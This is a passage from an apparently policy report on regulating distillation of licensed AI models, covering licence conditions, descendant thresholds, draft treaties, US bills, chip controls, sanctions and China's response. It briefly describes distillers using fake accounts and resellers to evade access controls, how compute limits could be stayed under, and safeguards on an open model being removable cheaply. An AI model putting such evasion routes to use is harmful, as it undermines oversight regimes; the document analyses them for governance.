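Licence conditions would preserve evidence that investigators could not recreate later. B might release its student model a year after closing its account, and by then A would have deleted many of its records unless the licence required it to keep them. The drawback is that A would have to store information about all its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The authority could limit this harm by requiring A to keep payment details and query counts for several years but the text of prompts for only a few months. An investigator would then know that B had bought a large number of answers, but not what they contained.

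Conditions also give A some power over its competitors, because if A decides which customers are distillers, it can cut off a rival and cite its licence as the reason. An authority that imposed such conditions would need to give customers a way to appeal.

A developer that publishes its teacher's weights cannot meet most of these conditions, because it cannot monitor the model's users and they can leave out the software that adds the watermark. The authority would have to forbid publication or accept that the model will have students the authority cannot trace. It can do nothing about weights that are already public, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them.

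### Which models each design reaches

The table shows how the designs apply to the four cases. It shows the two versions of the inheritance rule separately because the New York clause was much narrower than the rule Pistillo and Villalobos propose. The broad version is assumed to cover later generations too.

| Design | A's own student | B's student | E's student, made abroad | D's open model, two generations on |
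|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 clause | Only if the final run cost over $5 million | No, B is not a large developer | No, unless E is a large developer active in New York and the run cost over $5 million | No |
| Broad inheritance rule | Yes | Yes, if the authority can prove the link | Only if someone offers it in the country | Yes, but the link is hard to prove |
| Tenfold lower threshold | No | No | No | No |
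| Capability test | Yes, if it is dangerous | Yes, if it is dangerous | Only if someone offers it in the country | Yes, if the test comes before publication |
| Regulation of large companies | Yes | No | Only if E is large and does business in the country | No |
| Conditions on A's licence | Yes, A must declare it | Not regulated, but harder to make and easier to trace | Not regulated, but harder to make | Almost no effect |

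A training licence could most easily extend to models that a licensed developer distils from its own, because the developer is already under supervision and has all the records. Letting it distil freely would be hard to justify when a licence condition could require it to declare the distillation with almost no extra work.

An authority could decide whether a distilled model needs a licence by testing its capabilities or by requiring its developer to prove which models it was distilled from. For most start-ups, the test is probably the lighter burden, because a model that scores poorly needs no further scrutiny. If every model distilled from a licensed one needed a licence, a developer would need one even for a model that could only summarise customer emails. An authority could combine the two approaches by having developers declare their teacher models and requiring a full test only if one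 of those teachers was licensed.

A domestic rule can do little about E's student because E is abroad. Eden notes that the 2025 Act applied to models developed, deployed or operated in New York, which in theory included those of Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance. But the Act offered no way to enforce it against a company with no presence in the United States. If E publishes its weights and a domestic cloud company sells access to the model, the authority can regulate the cloud company instead. That would not stop E, or anyone who downloads the model and runs it privately.

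D's model is the hardest to regulate through its ancestry. D may not know that B's student learned from A's model, and D never had an account that A could have monitored. The capability test is the only design in the table that covers D's model without relying on its ancestry.

### How much teacher output makes a descendant

Any rule that treats a model as a descendant of a licensed model needs a minimum amount of training on the licensed model's output. If a single answer were enough, almost every new language model would count as a descendant, because the web is full of chatbot text. The obvious ways to set a higher minimum do not work well.

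In the earlier example of a downloaded model, the teacher's answers made up less than 0.07% of all the training data. A 1% threshold would not cover that student model, and a developer could get below almost any threshold by adding more ordinary text. The 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for fine-tuning would allow up to 2.25 trillion tokens of answers in a training set of the same size, 225 times as many as in the example.

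A threshold based on the number of training examples would be no better. The student model in *LIMO* learned from only 817 examples and did well in competition mathematics, so a minimum of 10,000 would miss it. A minimum of 500 would include it, but would also include many classroom projects.

A rule could instead depend on the developer's purpose. A model would count as a descendant of another model if its developer deliberately collected that model's outputs, or bought them from someone else, to train on them. This would cover purchased transcripts but not outputs scraped incidentally from web pages. With suitable wording, it would also cover training in which the teacher model only grades the student's attempts. The evidence would be scripts, invoices and internal messages, which an authority can demand from a domestic company.

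A rule based on purpose alone would cover many trivial projects, so it could add a test of effect. If B fine-tuned a downloaded model on A's answers, it can run the same tests on the original and fine-tuned versions. A large improvement in a dangerous skill would make the student a regulated descendant, while a change in writing style would not. The comparison is harder if B mixed the answers into its original training data. B would have no earlier version to test, and training one without the answers would take as much compute as the first run.

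The rule should also say when a model's ancestry stops counting. Otherwise D's model would pass its status to every model that learned from it, including very weak ones. The authority could exempt a descendant that tests well below the dangerous level, as the EU does for weak models above its compute threshold. Models trained on that descendant's outputs would then not inherit the status from it.

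### Who has to prove it

The authority could rarely prove from the finished model alone that B distilled A's model, so it would need B's training records or A's records of B's account.

If the burden of proof fell on developers instead, B would have to show that none of its training data came from a licensed model, which could mean accounting for trillions of tokens. A large company might manage that, but a small developer that used a public dataset often cannot find out who or what wrote the text in it.

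It would probably be better to divide the burden. Every developer above a low compute level would declare the models it had deliberately used as teachers. The authority would need some evidence before it questioned a declaration, such as a watermark or a match with A's account records. B would then have to produce its training data, and if it refused or claimed to have lost the data, the authority could assume the suspicion was correct.

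Developers who make honest mistakes need protection, especially those further down the chain. If B falsely declared that its student had no teacher, D had no reason to doubt it. New York's 2026 law already excuses incorrect statements about risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A rule on ancestry could treat D the same way, while still requiring it to test its model once the false declaration was discovered.

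Penalties for false declarations would have to be high. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the version it replaced. If a false declaration carried the same $1 million penalty and the authority discovered one in four, B would pay an average of $250,000 for lying, which is half of what it spent on training and possibly less than the cost of complying.

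### How draft international agreements treat distillation

A treaty could apply these rules in many countries at once. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set compute thresholds, while the others focus on verification and do not specify numbers. The four would ban training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only two of them have separate rules for post-training, the later training of an existing model.

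Only one of the drafts examined here states how to count a distilled model's training compute. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) says it "includes training of both the distilled model and the larger model". The larger model's training counts if that model provided "synthetic data or other training input", which is broad enough to include grades it gave to the smaller model's outputs. Aguirre would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require registration of those above 10²⁵.

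Under this method, B's student has a total of just over 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost all of it from A's training run. B could still train the student but would have to register it. If D's total then includes B's, D's model also exceeds 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The method therefore works like an inheritance rule for every generation. It has the same defect, because a tiny student that learned almost nothing would have as high a total as a very capable one.

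The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does not mention distillation in its articles on definitions and training. Its definition of a training run covers training a student model but not generating the teacher model's answers, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes "data generation". Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so the treaty's technical body could forbid distillation in those runs by leaving it off the list. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, from a related draft treaty published online, defines a training run the same way and also lists data generation.

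The institute's draft also puts much of the burden of proof on developers. They must report their training data in advance, and the technical body can refuse a run if its staff do not get enough access to the data. Inspectors could search the data for a teacher model's answers, which is far more reliable than looking for traces in the finished model. They could also ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run, or a whole class of runs, if they saw worrying abilities.

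Training the downloaded model on 10 billion tokens of answers takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below this draft's limit of 10²² FLOP, so it would need no approval. The developer could use about 55 billion tokens before reaching the limit. According to Scher and colleagues, the 16 H100 chips that could reach that limit in a week cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips would finish the 10-billion-token run in about 30 hours, and the draft does not require a cluster of that size to be in a monitored facility.

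The draft addresses distillation mainly by limiting new teacher models, which leaves older models as the main risk. It bans post-training those older models with more than 10²³ FLOP, but distilling from a model does not require changing it.

Countries outside the agreement would not have to follow any of these limits. The draft would deny them AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. That could stop E from training its own large base model, but it would do much less to stop E from downloading an existing one and distilling a stronger model into it, since 16 chips would be enough.

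## Government measures against developers abroad

Developer E trained its student model in a country where the government that licensed Developer A has no inspectors or courts. That government can still withhold things E may want, such as answers from A's model, advanced chips, and access to customers, banks and investors in A's country. The United States has no licensing scheme, but it has used or threatened all of these measures against Chinese AI companies.

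### Access to the teacher

The White House set out its policy in NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios sent to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's four commitments: to tell American AI companies what the government knows about foreign distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, develop defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties. It was also more cautious about what distillers gain than the security agencies' September advisory. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that distillers' much cheaper products could seem as good as the originals on some benchmarks.

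Companies were slow to coordinate because they compete with one another. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that they shared little about distillation in April because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The organisation of the article's author has asked the antitrust authorities for guidance, and the article calls on them to issue a statement like the one that cleared the sharing of cybersecurity information in 2014. Congress could then put the exemption into law.

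Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026, and it went to the House science committee. MeriTalk reports that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them.

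American providers already refuse customers in China, so these measures mainly concern resellers and false accounts. Some resellers operate in third countries, where the United States needs other governments' help. In April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Restricting access to a teacher model can slow the development of new student models, but it cannot recall a student whose weights are already public. The best evidence of a slowdown comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This claim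 rests on a single unnamed source, and very large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. If the source is right, though, Z.ai relied on the outputs of American models enough that losing access to them disrupted its plans.

### A bill to name and punish distillers

The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would create a procedure for identifying distillers. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later. The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), recorded the committee vote as 43 to 0 and a full House vote as pending. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

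As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The distiller must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from signs such as coordinated accounts, a focus on particular abilities, or timing that fits another model's development. The definition excludes training that complies with the owner's terms.

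This definition would cover E if it queried A's model through a reseller's fake accounts. It fits less well if E bought saved transcripts, because all three conditions describe how someone queried the model, and E did not query it. The definition would not cover a developer who trains on the outputs of E's published student, since that student is not a closed American model. The penalties would not apply to developer B either, because they apply only to foreign persons.

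The State Department would have 180 days to assess who had carried out attacks or sold fraudulent access, and would then publish the attackers' names. Within 210 days of the bill's enactment, export officials would vote on adding companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send them. Read literally, the bill applies this vote only to companies identified after the first assessment is complete, so the companies accused so far would avoid it unless officials caught them again. The committee's amendments may have changed this.

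Just Security expects the assessment to be useful even if no sanctions follow, because it could show how much each company depended on distillation. That is not yet clear from the public record.

### Chips

A supplier needs a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and officials refuse applications by default (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). As far as public reports show, the Commerce Department had not listed any company for distillation by early December 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek was reportedly to be listed for contributing to China's military and intelligence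 services (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*).

Two of the eight companies accused of distillation were already on the Entity List for other reasons. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs, and it added Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, in January 2025 over its support for China's military modernisation. If Anthropic is right, the listing did not stop Zhipu from distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. A listing does little against a company that hides its identity by using other people's accounts. It also restricts only what suppliers send to the company, so Americans can still download its models.

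A broader chip measure, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing it rents, so it covers ByteDance, which reportedly banned distillation, as well as Moonshot.

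Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation would affect Chinese companies sooner than limits on computing, because they disrupt post-training for intermediate releases. Limits on computing would matter most for pre-training new flagship models. Pre-training requires far more computing than distillation. A developer with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, could train a dense model with 3 trillion weights on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers in about two days. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take more than eight years. Both would take less time for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, but pre-training would still take 1,500 times as long.

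Chip controls therefore do little to stop distillation into an existing model. In November, Z.ai showed the value of having one when it released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion weights, while GLM-5.5 was still delayed.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited by The Business Times. The company has been looking for more computing capacity in Europe. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, some of which train partly on domestic chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors.

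Congress may tighten the controls through its year-end defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December to include three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
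- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

All three measures concern hardware. Just Security wrote in the spring that H.R. 8283 might also become part of the defence bill, but neither Eastland nor *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the measures under discussion. Congress had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, so a distillation clause was still possible.

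### The home market

A government can also refuse to buy from a foreign developer, or forbid domestic companies to use its models. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", which keeps them out of defence contracts, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Companies are listed for alleged connections with China's military, whether or not they have distilled any models.

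The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China examined the wider use of Chinese models in a joint report on 20 November 2026. They had obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading ones. Much of this use is hard to track. The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They based this conclusion partly on the September advisory, so the two are not fully independent.

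They recommend that the United States build its own alternative to the Chinese models, find out which models are running, share threat information and strengthen defences, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the Republican chairmen behind the report will no longer lead the committees that could act on it. But tougher measures against distillation have support in both parties, as the 43–0 vote on H.R. 8283 showed.

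Market restrictions can limit the use of a student model whose weights are already public, at least among users who obey the law. A government could order its agencies to stop running E's model and forbid domestic cloud companies to offer it. Enforcement would be harder than with physical equipment. The committees compare the problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove, and point out that someone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Weight fingerprints could help because they can identify modified copies of a model, though not students distilled from it, but an inspector would need access to the weights inside each product.

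A market ban cannot stop criminals or people in other countries from using a model. The committees cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks in September and October. They also warn that people could remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

### Finance

The strongest financial measure is a blocking sanction, which freezes a company's property in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with the company. H.R. 8283 would allow, but not require, the President to impose one on any foreign company that the assessment identified as a distiller or a seller of fraudulent access. The President could also act without the bill by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). ICT Business' *China Responds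 to US AI Sanctions Threat* reports that in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade restrictions would be options against covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft.

Alibaba has shares listed in New York and customers around the world, so a blocking sanction would badly hurt the company and its American shareholders. A private company with few foreign assets would have less to lose. The resellers may be easier targets than the developers because they need international payments to buy access in bulk.

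Sanctions would have an uncertain effect on published weights. Just Security warns that sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open models. IEEPA does not authorize the President to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company that runs freely downloaded weights could argue that the weights are informational materials too, but no court appears to have decided this. The argument would not help a company that pays the sanctioned developer for API access.

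### China's response

On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the threatened American sanctions a double standard, saying that American companies had distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. On 9 September, the ministry again rejected the accusations and repeated its threat, but also offered talks on an equal footing (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

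The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be, but China's responses to other American restrictions suggest what they might include. On 22 June, two weeks after the Pentagon expanded its list, China announced restrictions on 56 American entities. AP (2026) reports that ten of them, all connected with the military, could no longer receive Chinese exports with both civilian and military uses. In August, China imposed further sanctions in response to a ban on imported Chinese drones and restrictions on goods allegedly made with forced labour, according to Fortune (2026). Sanctions over distillation could therefore hurt American companies that have nothing to do with AI.

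China could also limit foreign access to its models. On 16 October, its government proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export-control catalogue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions that would require a licence. Exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, though it was still unclear what counts as exporting a model. These rules could reduce future open releases, but neither they nor American rules can recall weights that have already been published.

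### Objections and replies

The Chinese ministry mainly objects that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. H.R. 8283 partly addresses this by exempting training that complies with the model owner's terms. The distinction between permitted and unpermitted distillation also answers much of the charge of a double standard, since licences like DeepSeek's allow distillation.

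The objection is stronger where the distiller used its own name. The bill as introduced treats breaking a term against training as an "attack", even without false accounts or technical tricks. An American provider could therefore expose a foreign university to sanctions over an experiment by changing its own terms of service. The ministry similarly complains that the United States is using state power to support unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions. Congress could instead punish only using false identities and bypassing controls. But a foreign developer could then distil through an account in its own name until the provider banned it.

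The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, considers existing law too weak against large, coordinated campaigns but wants H.R. 8283 changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. For example, the bill could apply only above a minimum scale. That threshold would have to account for more than the number of queries, since about a thousand good examples can be enough to improve a student model's reasoning.

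Restrictions could also hurt Americans who rely on cheap models. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The ministry has an interest in citing them, but the House committees also found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Supporters of sanctions can answer that dependence will become more expensive to reverse, as it did with Huawei. Just Security recommends general licences for harmless uses and time for companies to change suppliers. Punishing the developer without banning its published weights would spare most users but leave the distilled model in circulation.

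Sanctions also differ from a licensing rule that several countries share. A licensing authority would judge whether a student was dangerous, using the same standard for B at home and E abroad. H.R. 8283 would apply to foreigners who took capabilities from an American company without permission. E could therefore face sanctions for a harmless student, while the bill would not cover a dangerous student that A had authorised. Enforcement would also depend on diplomacy, as the decision to hold off listing DeepSeek showed.

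Just Security calls that discretion an advantage, because the President can offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops its campaigns and makes commitments that others can verify. The offer could work on a developer that still needs American chips, customers or banks, but it gives the government little power over one that needs none of them. Even a successful bargain would not cover other developers who train on the weights E has already published.
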